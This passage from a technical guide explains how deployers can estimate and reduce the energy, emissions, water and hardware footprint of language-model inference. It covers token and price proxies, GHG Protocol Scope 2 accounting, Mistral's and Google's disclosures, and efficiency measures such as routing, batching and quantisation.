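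Their second study, *The Real Cost of Context*, compared a newer Mistral model's API with 15 set-ups on their own hardware. The closest match in speed was a server handling one request at a time, which a commercial provider is unlikely to do. Even that server took 3.9 milliseconds per token, while the API took 6.7. Similar speed is therefore weak evidence of similar energy use.

### Token counts

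Token counts are a better proxy if the deployer knows roughly how large the model is. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli et al., 2026) estimates accelerator energy from a model's size and its input and output tokens, and came within 5% to 27% of measured values for four models. The test was easier than it looks because the researchers had tuned their formula to measurements from the same study they used to check it, and it covered only prompts and answers of 500 tokens each.

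Energy use is not proportional to token count. In *Compression Method Matters* (2026), cutting total tokens by 17.4% reduced the energy use of a very small model on a consumer graphics card by only 4.8%. *Green AI* (2026) found that energy per output token in code completion rose with context length, even with output capped at 128 tokens.

Many deployers use EcoLogits, a free Python library that estimates energy from the number of output tokens and the size of the model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, describes EcoLogits as particularly suitable for comparing open and closed models because it includes size estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. EcoLogits returns a minimum and a maximum, and *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) reports the maximum as a conservative upper bound. This is sensible for short prompts, but the maximum may be far too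 low for long ones because EcoLogits doesn't count input tokens.

### Price

Price works best as an upper limit on energy use, and only for open models, because competition between hosts keeps profit margins low. Epoch AI calculated that an H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at full speed could generate a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B for 22 cents, but hosts charged $3.50 on average in early 2025. Epoch AI inferred that the hosts' chips ran at about 10% of full speed and used that figure in its ChatGPT estimate.

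The same prices give a rough upper limit on energy. A host that spent the whole $3.50 per million tokens on renting chips could rent an H100 for 1.75 hours. At 1,050 watts, that is 1.8 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or 0.55 Wh for a 300-token answer. The measured 0.21 Wh is below this limit, but the 1.99 Wh that Jegham and colleagues estimated is above it, unless the host charged far more than average or sold at a loss.

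For a closed model, the price sets a much looser upper limit on energy use, since it includes an unknown profit. Epoch AI also warns that providers can take different margins on different models, and can serve a model more cheaply by generating tokens more slowly, so a model priced at half as much per token doesn't necessarily use half the energy.

### What the providers disclose

Google is the only large provider to have published a per-prompt energy figure with a documented method, a median of 0.24 Wh for May 2025. Savannah Goodman, who leads Google's advanced energy labs, told reporters there was little consensus on how to measure even text generation, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

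OpenAI has published Altman's sentence and the page for teachers, which states that energy benchmarks for "models like GPT-4 aren't yet published". In July 2025, the French company Mistral published the life-cycle emissions of a short chat session. Willison (2026) called this the best data available, but regretted that it didn't separate training from inference. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* points out that the three companies' figures can't be compared, because they use different units and boundaries and describe different workloads.

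Anthropic appears to have published no energy figures for its models. The only explicit source for this is a company blog post, Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*, so a deployer that uses Claude should ask Anthropic directly. The post also found no official or independently measured per-prompt energy figure for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

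Providers withhold energy figures partly for commercial reasons, because energy per prompt would help a competitor work out a model's size and running costs. Epoch AI argues that the secrecy also hurts the companies, since exaggerated estimates circulate when they publish no figures.

### Calculating a range

A deployer can turn these methods into a range in about a day's work:

1. Record the token counts that the API returns for a typical week, with uncached input, cached input and output listed separately. Output should include hidden reasoning tokens. Calculate the mean for each completed task.
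2. Choose two open models as stand-ins, one probably less energy-intensive than the provider's model and one probably more so. Look up their throughput on a busy server at a similar prompt length.
3. Apply the equation to both, with a low PUE for the first model and a high one for the second.
4. Multiply both results by 1.31 to cover quiet hours, networking and spare machines.
5. Compare the range with a second method, such as a price ceiling or a figure from the provider. If they disagree, widen the range or explain the difference.
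6. Report both ends with the date, the model's version and the assumptions.

Suppose the Belgian furniture retailer's chatbot reads 500 tokens and writes 300 for each enquiry. The low estimate uses Nemotron Ultra, which writes 5,200 tokens per second on a server drawing 7.14 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.1, that comes to 0.13 Wh. The high estimate uses DeepSeek-R1, which writes 1,300 tokens per second on a larger server drawing 8.75 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.4, that comes to 0.79 Wh. The adjustment in step 4 raises the range to 0.16 to 1.0 Wh per enquiry.

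That is a sixfold range, but it is still precise enough to base a decision on. At 20,000 enquiries a month, the chatbot uses between 3 and 21 kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI puts the average US household at 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so even the high end is under 3% of one household's monthly use. The retailer can reasonably spend its effort elsewhere, unless its traffic or its prompts grow.

### What makes the range too low

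Longer prompts can push the true figure above the whole range. Suppose the retailer adds its returns policy and part of its catalogue to every enquiry, bringing each prompt to 5,000 tokens. In the tests that Oviedo and colleagues collected, throughput at that length fell to 720 tokens per second for Nemotron Ultra and 378 for DeepSeek-R1. The same calculation then gives 1.2 to 3.5 Wh, all above the earlier range. Caching the repeated text would reduce the energy used by an amount that depends on the provider.

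Energy use keeps rising as prompts get longer. *The Real Cost of Context* measured accelerator energy for prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens on a Mistral model that activates only 6 billion parameters per token. Its fitted formula gives 0.45 Wh for a 500-token answer after a 10,000-token prompt, 2.1 Wh after 100,000 tokens and 5.9 Wh after 200,000. For the much larger GPT-4o, Epoch AI calculated about 2.5 Wh at 10,000 tokens and 40 Wh at 100,000, although it assumed none of the newer techniques for handling long prompts.

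Agents combine long contexts with many calls. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed one engineer's use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, over ten weeks and 752 tasks. Of the nearly one billion tokens, 94.8% were cached context that the model re-read, and only 0.4% were output. The estimated total was about 10 kWh (13 Wh per task) with EcoLogits and about 250 kWh (330 Wh per task) with the researchers' own estimator, which counts the energy of re-reading the cache. Nobody has validated either estimator on such long contexts, so the true figure is uncertain, but the higher estimate stayed well above the lower one under every assumption the researchers varied.

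An agent's logs can also be incomplete. When Claude Code passed work to a subagent (a second copy of the assistant with its own context), the main log recorded only the subagent's last call, which understated the subagents' tokens tenfold. Correcting this changed the energy estimate by only about 5% for this engineer, who delegated little, but it would matter more for a team that runs many agents in parallel.

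Token counts do not include the energy that tools use. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements of a coding agent working on 50 software tasks, on a machine with two recent Nvidia accelerators. The accelerators used 56% of the machine's power, and the CPUs, which run programs and tests as well as supporting the model, used 24%. An estimate based on accelerators alone would have missed 44% of the energy. According to measurements in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026), more elaborate agents generally use more energy.

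A deployer that runs agents should take its token counts from the full logs, including subagents and cached input, and add the metered energy of any tools that run on its own machines. For the model itself, it should calculate one estimate that assigns no energy to re-reading cached input and another that includes it. For the engineer using Claude Code, the researchers' estimator gave about 37 kilowatt-hours without re-reading and about 250 with it, so reporting only the lower figure would hide most of the uncertainty.

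## Converting electricity into emissions, water and hardware

A deployer that knows how many watt-hours a prompt takes can estimate the greenhouse gases, waste and ecosystem damage covered by the Montréal Declaration's tenth principle. Each conversion multiplies the energy, or the machine time used, by another factor. These factors are often less certain than the energy figure, and the company making the calculation can choose some of them.

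Google's median Gemini text prompt of May 2025, at 0.24 Wh, makes a good example because Elsworth and colleagues published the factors they used.

| Quantity | Calculation | Gemini prompt | Montréal clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions from electricity | Energy × emissions per kWh | 0.083 g (local grids) or 0.023 g (after clean-power purchases) | 1 |
| Emissions from hardware | Emissions from making the machines ÷ their working life × time used | 0.010 g | 1 |
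| Water for cooling | Computing energy × water usage effectiveness (WUE) | 0.26 mL | 3 |
| Water for generating power | Total energy × litres used per kWh generated | No figure | 3 |
| Metals | Metals in the machines ÷ working life × time used | No figure | 3, and 4 for supply chains |
| Electronic waste | Weight of the machines ÷ working life × time used | No figure | 2 |

### Two ways to count the same electricity

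The first row has two answers because companies count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Google's data centres ran on grids that emitted an average of 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024, so a prompt that uses 0.00024 kWh emits 0.083 grams. Google subtracts 251 grams per kilowatt-hour for the carbon-free power it has bought, which leaves 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.023 grams per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues used the lower factor, added 0.010 grams for hardware and reported 0.03 grams. The total would have been 0.09 grams with the grid factor. The Decoder criticised the choice because buying clean power on paper does not change what the data centre runs on.

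The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, whose accounting rules most large companies follow, calls these emissions "Scope 2" and requires companies to report them in two ways. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates. The *market-based* method uses the emissions of the power that the company has contracted to buy. The contract may be a *power purchase agreement*, a long-term deal for the output of a particular wind or solar farm, or a *certificate*, a tradable record of one megawatt-hour of renewable generation that a company can buy without buying the electricity itself.

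The location-based method suits comparisons because it gives two companies the same figure if they do the same work on the same grid. However, it gives almost no credit to a company that pays for a new wind farm. The market-based method does credit that company, and its defenders argue that this directs corporate money to clean power. But it gives the same credit to a company that buys cheap certificates from a decades-old dam, which would have generated the electricity anyway.

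A data centre's calculated emissions also depend on whether its renewable electricity certificates are matched to its consumption by the year or by the hour. Suppose it uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or 240 a day, and buys certificates each day for 240 megawatt-hours of solar power generated over eight hours around noon. Annual matching counts its emissions as zero, but under hourly matching solar covers only the 80 megawatt-hours used during those eight hours, a third of the total, and the data centre has to account for emissions from the rest.

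The GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match their clean power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour. It also proposed that the power must plausibly be able to reach the buyer. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both proposals among nearly 1,100 responses, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Some respondents thought the rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all, while others thought they were needed for purchases to finance new plants. In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, do not expect another consultation before the second quarter of 2027, so the current rules will apply for some time.

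The location-based figure is the better starting point for clause 1 of the Montréal principle, which concerns the infrastructure's emissions. A contract that gets a new plant built also counts as mitigation, so an assessor should ask for both figures and for the age of the plants behind the contracts. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the Belgian retailer's chatbot, estimated earlier to use 3 to 21 kilowatt-hours a month, would emit roughly 1 to 7 kilograms monthly.

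### What happened when Microsoft dropped its certificates

In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying short-term certificates from existing renewable plants and removed them from its accounts. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives both Scope 2 figures, in millions of tonnes, for the years to June 2024 and June 2025:

| Method | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 9.96 | 12.03 | +21% |
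| Market-based | 0.26 | 2.71 | More than tenfold |

The location-based figure rose roughly in line with electricity use, which grew by 24%. Nearly all of the market-based increase came from the change in accounting. Purchased electricity went from 2% of Microsoft's reported emissions to 13%, according to the news site ESG Dive. If Microsoft had used location-based figures in its total, the share would have been about 38% in the first year and 40% in the second.

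Microsoft still relies heavily on long-term contracts. In North America its location-based emissions were 6.27 million tonnes and its market-based emissions 1,232 tonnes. The company also says it reached 100% "direct renewable electricity" in the same year that it reported 2.7 million tonnes of emissions from electricity. The two claims are compatible because the 100% target counts the renewable share of ordinary grid power as well as the power Microsoft contracted for.

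Microsoft said it had reconsidered how well the certificates served its climate goal and would put the money into longer-term investments. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) agrees that the change looks bad on paper but could, if Microsoft follows through, do more for the power sector. About half of Microsoft's contracted clean capacity is not yet running.

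A trend in market-based emissions can therefore reflect a company's clean-energy purchases more than its operations. Google's claim that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year is based on market-based factors, which fell from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. With location-based factors, which fell from 366 to 345, the reduction would still have been about 35-fold, almost all of it from using less energy per prompt.

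### Water on site and elsewhere

Google's water figure covers only cooling at its data centres. Computers used 0.22 of the prompt's 0.24 Wh, which at a WUE of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour comes to 0.25 mL of water. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.26 mL, presumably from unrounded inputs. The figure includes water that evaporates but not water the site returns. Google consumes about 80% of the water it withdraws, so the same prompt withdraws about 0.33 mL.

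Many power stations also evaporate water to cool their steam. At an assumed 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, this adds 0.72 mL to the prompt's water use, bringing the total to about 1 mL. Bahi and colleagues note that this indirect use can exceed the water used for on-site cooling, particularly on grids that depend on steam-driven power stations. By one estimate, cited in *Expert Assessment* (2025), training GPT-3 used 5.4 million litres in total, including 700,000 for on-site cooling.

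Google's study led to a dispute over whether to count off-site water. Elsworth and colleagues described their figure of 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 and 50 mL. Shaolei Ren, who co-authored the study that produced the 50 mL estimate, objected that Google had compared its on-site water use with his highest total, according to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*. Ren is right that the comparison is invalid, but adding off-site water at the rate assumed above would still leave Google's figure far below 50 mL. The remaining gap is partly because his study concerned GPT-3, a much older model.

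A data centre can also report zero on-site water use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes one with a closed cooling loop that evaporates nothing, so all the water its work consumes is used at power stations. The paper concludes that policy should target cooling systems and power generation rather than the characteristics of AI workloads. Those targets are sound, but workloads matter too. Water use at power stations is proportional to electricity use, so a model that needs half the energy also needs half the water.

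Cooling without evaporation takes more electricity, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains. Suppose a site with a PUE of 1.1 and a WUE of 1.15 switches to dry cooling, which raises its PUE to 1.3 and cuts its on-site water use to zero. If power stations again use 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, total water per kilowatt-hour of computing falls 12%, from 4.45 litres to 3.9, while emissions from electricity rise 18%. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how scarce water is near the site and near the power stations, which a single total doesn't show.

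Chip factories also use water, and they may be on a different continent from the data center. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites one major operator that attributes more than 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain. Clause 3 of the Montréal principle covers every stage of the equipment's life, so reporting WUE alone does not satisfy it. An assessor should ask for on-site water use by location, and for at least an estimate of the water used in electricity generation and chip manufacturing.

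### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

The fullest accounting by a model provider is Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the result. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, running Mistral Large 2, emitted 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent, consumed 45 mL of water, and used up metals and minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, the metal life-cycle assessors use as a common unit for scarce materials.

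The figures are location-based and cover the whole server, its cooling and the manufacture of the hardware, but not users' devices. Mistral also published totals for the model as of January 2025: 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent. It labels these as the footprint of training but adds "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much serving they include.

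Mistral's reported emissions per answer are 38 times Google's per prompt, or about 12 times with location-based accounting for Google's electricity. Outsiders cannot determine what explains the remaining gap, because Mistral published neither the watt-hours nor the split of emissions between electricity and hardware. The services also differ, since Mistral's 400-token answer came from one large model, while Google's median prompt may have gone to a small one. Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but Google's 0.26 mL covers only the data centre's cooling.

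Mistral's boundary is closer to the "entire life cycle" in clause 1, but Google's energy figure is better measured. Mistral calls its study a first approximation and acknowledges that it had to estimate the impact of making GPUs, a significant part of the total. Its figures are most useful for comparing one Mistral model with another. The study found that impacts are roughly proportional to model size, so a model ten times larger has about ten times the impact for the same number of tokens.

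### Spreading the hardware over the prompts

A prompt's share of embodied emissions is the emissions from making the server, divided by the seconds the server will spend working and multiplied by the server time the prompt takes. The 300-token answer from the previous section took 0.13 seconds on a server with eight H100 accelerators. NVIDIA estimates that making one H100 emits 164 kilograms. In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) estimate 225 kilograms, and find that making eight accelerators has about as much impact as making the rest of the server.

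| Assumption | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Making one H100 | 164 kg | 225 kg |
| Making the whole server | 2,600 kg | 3,600 kg |
| Service life | Six years | Three years |
| Share of that time spent working | 100% | 50% |
| **Emissions per answer** | **0.002 g** | **0.010 g** |

The fivefold range comes mostly from the hardware's service life and the share of time it is in use, which operators know but rarely publish. The same answer uses 0.31 Wh of electricity, which emits 0.107 grams at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, so hardware adds between 2% and 9%. On a hydroelectric grid at 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity emits 0.009 grams, and hardware could account for half the total.

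Studies of real chips also find that most of their climate impact comes from use. *More than Carbon* (2025), based on a teardown of an Nvidia A100, attributes 96% of the chip's climate impact in AI training to use, though manufacturing accounts for most of the toxicity and nutrient pollution of water. For Google's own chips, an assessment quoted in *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) gives 38 to 114 grams of embodied emissions per 10¹⁸ operations and 316 to 929 grams from electricity, based on the local grid, which makes hardware about 11% of the total. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the share at about 25%, probably because it credits Google's clean-power purchases. Cleaner electricity raises hardware's share of the total because it doesn't reduce embodied emissions.

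The two H100 estimates have similar totals but differ by component. Morand and colleagues attribute 176 kilograms to memory and 16 to the processor, while NVIDIA attributes 68 and 42. Their model assumes a fixed memory density and uses data from an Intel factory in 2016 and 2017, because no newer open data exist. Morand and colleagues could not assess NVIDIA's B200 and B300, which have since replaced the H100 in sales, for lack of published specifications. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2026, found 60 to 150 kilograms for each of eight cards. Taking the A100 apart changed its carbon estimate by less than 2% but its estimates for minerals and metals by up to 33%.

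The data on metals are the weakest. Morand and colleagues estimate that making a card uses up metals equivalent to about 6 grams of antimony. At Mistral's 0.16 milligrams per answer, 38,000 answers would account for an entire card. At the throughput assumed above, a busy card generates that many 400-token answers in about 15 hours, and it lasts for years. Mistral's figure must therefore include much more than the cards, assume much lower use, or rest on different data, but the published summary doesn't show which. An assessor can use the figure to confirm that a provider has looked at metals, but not to compare two services.

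Strong sustainability concerns total impacts. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 700,000 tonnes, with a range of 430,000 to 1.07 million. That equals the yearly emissions allowance of about 700,000 people if everyone stayed within planetary limits.

Electronic waste can be spread over prompts in the same way. If the server weighs 130 kilograms (an assumption) and runs constantly for six years, the 300-token answer accounts for about 0.09 milligrams of scrap. That mass is a poor measure of harm, which depends on whether someone reuses, recycles or dumps the machine, and Morand and colleagues report that data on the end of life are lacking. Company reports don't supply these data. Microsoft's waste table separates hazardous from non-hazardous waste and recycling from landfill, but has no line for servers or accelerators.

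Clause 2 is therefore easier to check by service life and repair than by a per-prompt figure. A server kept for six years instead of three accounts for half the scrap and embodied emissions per answer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) goes further, serving a 70-billion-parameter model on second-hand accelerators that cost $60 each. Reusing them causes no new manufacturing emissions, but old chips generally use more electricity per token, so reuse makes most sense where power is clean.

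### Moving work to cleaner power

A provider can also cut emissions without changing the model by running it where or when electricity is cleaner, which is called *carbon-aware scheduling*. Moving the 0.24 Wh prompt from a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour to one at 30 would cut its electricity emissions from 0.096 grams to 0.007. A provider can delay overnight summaries or bulk document processing until the middle of a sunny day. Live chatbot replies can't be postponed, so a provider can only change where they run, and distance adds some delay.

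Few measurements show how much moving workloads to cleaner grids reduces emissions. Elsworth and colleagues report that the emissions intensity of Google's electricity fell by a factor of 1.4 over a year, which they attribute jointly to where workloads ran and to clean-energy purchases. Google's two emission factors allow a rough separation of these effects. The location-based factor, which would fall if workloads moved to cleaner grids, fell by only 6%, including any improvement in the grids themselves. Clean-energy purchases account for most of the rest. Relocation may have saved more than 6% if the grids Google uses became dirtier over the year, but no published evidence shows that they did.

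Average grid figures can also exaggerate the benefit. If a hydroelectric region already exports its surplus, a data centre that moves there reduces those exports, and a gas plant in a neighbouring region may generate more to replace them. In the example above, the company's location-based emissions fall by more than 90%, but actual emissions may barely change. Some respondents to the GHG Protocol consultation argued that shifting load to cleaner hours or regions has a real effect and should be counted in emissions accounts, while others doubted that it reduces emissions meaningfully.

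Scheduling by time can require more hardware. Work that takes one server 24 hours needs three servers if it has to finish in eight, and unless other work fills the remaining hours, embodied emissions per prompt triple. From Google's 0.010 grams, that adds 0.020 grams to each prompt. For a 0.24 Wh prompt, the midday grid would have to be at least 83 grams per kilowatt-hour cleaner to offset this, before counting the electricity the idle servers use. Delaying work reduces emissions most when it fills machines that would otherwise sit idle.

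Low-carbon power can use a lot of water. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, so switching to hydroelectric power may reduce emissions but increase water use. Off-site water use per kilowatt-hour varies by a factor of 2.5 or more between national grids, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. A deployer that can choose the region where its provider runs the model should compare emissions and water use for each region before choosing, and record the choice.

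## Reducing the energy each task takes

Cleaner electricity lowers the emissions from each kilowatt-hour, and a deployer can also reduce the kilowatt-hours each task uses. A deployer that uses a model through an API chooses which model handles each request, the reasoning mode, and the length of prompts and answers. The provider controls batching, number formats, power settings and hardware. A company that runs an open model on its own machines controls nearly all of these.

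### Choosing the model and the reasoning mode

Choosing the right model usually saves more energy than anything else a deployer can do. In October 2026, Yang and Armour of the University of Oxford measured the effect of model choice across an unusually broad set of 86 open-weight models, released between July 2024 and August 2026. They ran the models on six hardware platforms, from a desktop graphics card to a server with eight H100 accelerators, using seven benchmarks that tested instruction following, knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and tool use. They kept each machine supplied with more requests than it could serve at once and metered only the accelerators. Many of the models can run with reasoning on or off, which gave 134 configurations in total.

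The main comparison covers 82 configurations, divided into three groups by the memory they need, with one reference machine for each group. A configuration counts as efficient if no other in its group scores at least as well on less energy. Of the 82, 21 were efficient. The other 61 used more energy than the lowest-energy alternative that scored at least as well, by a median factor of 2.6 to 4.8 depending on the group.

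The gap in energy use was as wide as 27-fold. On the same Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 accelerator, IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh, while Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Each energy figure is for one pass through a whole benchmark (the geometric mean across seven benchmarks), not for one question. Granite wrote out its reasoning and used all 30 billion of its parameters for every token, while Gemma skipped the written reasoning and activated only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time.

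Reasoning mode multiplied energy use by about 3.7 in this study but raised the score by a median of only 4.5 points out of 100. Of the 44 models tested with and without it, 8 scored lower with it on. The benefit varied by model family, with Nvidia's Nemotron models gaining a median of 20.6 points and Alibaba's Qwen models losing 0.7. In each group, the highest-scoring configuration used reasoning, but one without it came within five points using a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

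These results somewhat understate how well models do with reasoning, because the benchmarks capped the length of answers and marked an answer wrong if the cap cut it off before the result. Reasoning raised the share of answers that hit the cap from 3% to 17%. When Yang and Armour raised the cap for four models, their scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, and they used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. For the last doubling of the cap, each extra point took 1 Wh with one model and 239 Wh with another. Reasoning can therefore be worth its energy on hard problems, but deployers need to test it on their own tasks to know. For a customer-service chatbot, "off" is the better default.

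Deployers can't rely on token counts or release dates to identify energy-efficient models. Ranking models by the number of tokens they generated put 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Newer models scored higher, but energy used per point showed no detectable trend with release date. However, the sample contains few models from before mid-2025.

The smallest model is not always the best choice. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to reason step by step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that answered directly. On multiple-choice computer science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised the small model's accuracy from 38% to 43% and its energy use about 140-fold. The larger model reached 56% accuracy while using 42% more energy than the small model used when answering directly. The 140-fold increase is so large because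 each direct answer was a single token, and longer answers would narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that a somewhat larger model can be more accurate and use less energy than a weak model that reasons for longer.

### Shorter prompts and answers

Energy use rises with every token a model writes, so asking for short answers is the simplest measure after choosing the model. Masthan Ali and colleagues reviewed 123 studies of ways to save energy in serving. In one, more careful prompt wording saved 20 to 45% without reducing accuracy. In another, a compact output format cut the tokens generated by 15 to 49%, but accuracy fell.

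A hard cap on answer length is simple to implement but easy to set too low. Four of the Qwen configurations in the Oxford study hit the cap on 25 to 62% of requests, and a user whose answer stops mid-sentence will ask again. If energy per prompt falls but energy per resolved enquiry does not, that is a sign the cap is too tight.

Many chatbots also search a company's documents and add the best matches to the prompt. A stricter matching rule adds fewer matches. In one study in the review, a moderately strict rule saved 21% of the energy and a very strict one saved 51%, but the very strict rule reduced accuracy because the prompt sometimes lacked necessary information.

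Another approach is to compress the prompt with software that deletes the words it rates least important, but this can increase energy use and reduce accuracy. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026, Plexor Labs) tested this with about 28,000 requests to commercial models, using prompts at full length and cut to 70%, 50% and 30% of that length. At 30%, DeepSeek-Chat's answers grew from 21 tokens to 798, and its estimated energy use rose by up to 2,140%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini didn't show this increase and used less energy at one setting. Even the mildest compression cut the share of tasks completed correctly from about 26% to 1.5%.

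The energy figures are weak evidence, because Johnson estimated them from token counts with a formula that was off by about 40% in a preliminary check. The success rate on intact prompts was only 26%, so the results may not apply to a well-run service. The growth in answer length is more reliable, since it comes from a direct count. A deployer that compresses prompts should compare the average answer length and success rate before and after, and stop compressing if answers get longer or the success rate falls.

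Longer prompts also increase the energy used per output token, by an amount that depends on the model's design. Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, lengthened the context of four small models from 128 to 1,800 tokens. Energy per output token rose by 17 to 18% in the two models with an older attention design, in which each attention head keeps its own keys and values, and by 3 to 4% in the two whose heads share them. Time per token barely changed in any of the four, so a team that monitors only response time would miss the increase.

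### Sending easy requests to small models

A *router* is a program, often itself a small model, that selects which model should answer each request. Some routers estimate the difficulty of the request in advance. Others use a *cascade*, in which a small model answers first and passes the request to a larger one if its confidence is low.

The energy a cascade uses per request is:

E = E_small + (1 − s) × E_large

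A cascade, which sends every request to a small model first and passes on those it can't settle to a large one, saves energy only if s, the share of requests the small model settles by itself, is larger than E_small divided by E_large, the ratio of the two models' energy use per request. If the small model uses 0.1 Wh and the large one 1 Wh, s must be above 10%. At 70%, the average is 0.4 Wh per request, a saving of 60% over using the large model for everything. At 5%, the average is 1.05 Wh, more than the large model uses alone.

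Masthan Ali and colleagues report savings of 62% from a router that kept 99.1% of response quality and 67.5% from one that kept 93.6%. One cascade used up to 19.8 times less energy than other serving systems, while accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.8%.

Those averages don't show which requests lose accuracy. Suppose a service answers 100,000 requests a month and routing lowers its accuracy from 95% to 93%, adding 2,000 wrong answers. If these all fall among the 10,000 hardest requests, the error rate on that group rises by 20 percentage points, and those requests may be the ones that matter most. The failures show up as complaints and repeat questions from a particular group of users, so a deployer should score each type of request separately.

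The service can also reuse an earlier answer when a new question means nearly the same thing as a previous one, a technique called *semantic caching*. The review cites savings of about 25% in cost and 35% in emissions. The risk is that a user gets a confident answer to a different question. For a furniture retailer, the software that compares questions would rate "Is the oak table in stock?" and "Is the oak desk in stock?" as almost identical.

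### Batching

Batching, which lets many requests share each reading of the model's weights, is the most important measure providers can take. *Understanding Efficiency* reports a test that sent 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Each request used 0.12 Wh with a standard library that handled them one at a time, and 0.0096 Wh with a server that batches continuously. Part of this 12.5-fold reduction came from the server's faster code.

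The same study reports a further fall to 0.0011 Wh, about one-hundredth of the starting figure, when requests arrived at regular half-second intervals. This seems implausibly low, because the study puts the power of an idle chip at about 120 watts. At that power, a chip that receives one request every half-second uses at least 60 joules, or 0.017 Wh, per request, which is about fifteen times the reported figure. The measurement probably left out some of the time between requests.

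The Oxford study gives a more cautious estimate for larger models. Seven configurations on the eight-H100 server used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token (range 2.9 to 18.5) when serving one request at a time as under full load. Without batching, output fell 11-fold, while power draw fell only 1.5-fold.

Larger batches slow down each response. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured the wait between tokens as the batch grew from 1 request to 32. It rose by 9 to 34% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In mixture-of-experts models it rose 2.5- to 4.0-fold, because each request uses different parts of the model and the chip has to read all of them. When a batch is too large, text appears slowly, or the first word is long delayed because new requests have to queue for memory. Work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight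 summaries, can run in the largest batches that fit in memory.

### Quantisation

Model makers usually train and release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them in 8 bits or fewer, so the chip moves less data for each token and has more memory left for other requests.

Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models that differed only in whether the developer had released the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format, or FP8, an 8-bit format that recent accelerators can compute with directly. The FP8 versions used 27% less accelerator energy on average, and all but one used less than the BF16 version. The median change in score was −0.15 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

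*Understanding Efficiency* found the opposite for a different 8-bit format. With a popular software library, 8-bit models often used two to three times as much energy in decode as 32-bit ones. The software had to unpack the compressed weights before calculating with them, which added many small operations, and the chip drew considerable power while idle between them. So a claim that a model "runs in 8 bits" is not evidence that it saves energy. A deployer should ask which format the service uses and whether the hardware supports it directly, and should measure the energy use of both versions if it runs the model itself.

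Quantising a model below 8 bits saves more energy but risks a greater loss of accuracy. Masthan Ali and colleagues cite energy savings of up to 79% from 3-bit and 4-bit models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a loss of accuracy. A method that kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision saved 14%, with an accuracy loss of less than 1%. A badly quantised model still writes fluent text, so the damage shows only when someone compares its answers with the original model's on the same tasks.

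### Speculative decoding

*Speculative decoding* can produce several tokens for the same user from one reading of the weights. A small, fast program called a drafter proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. The full model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. The standard form of the method doesn't lower quality, because the full model accepts or generates every token the user receives.

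Suppose an ordinary pass uses 10 joules to produce one token, and drafting and checking four guesses raises that to 12 joules. If the model accepts three guesses, the pass produces four tokens, including one of the model's own, at 3 joules each. If it accepts none, the pass produces one token at 12 joules, which is 2 joules more than without the drafter.

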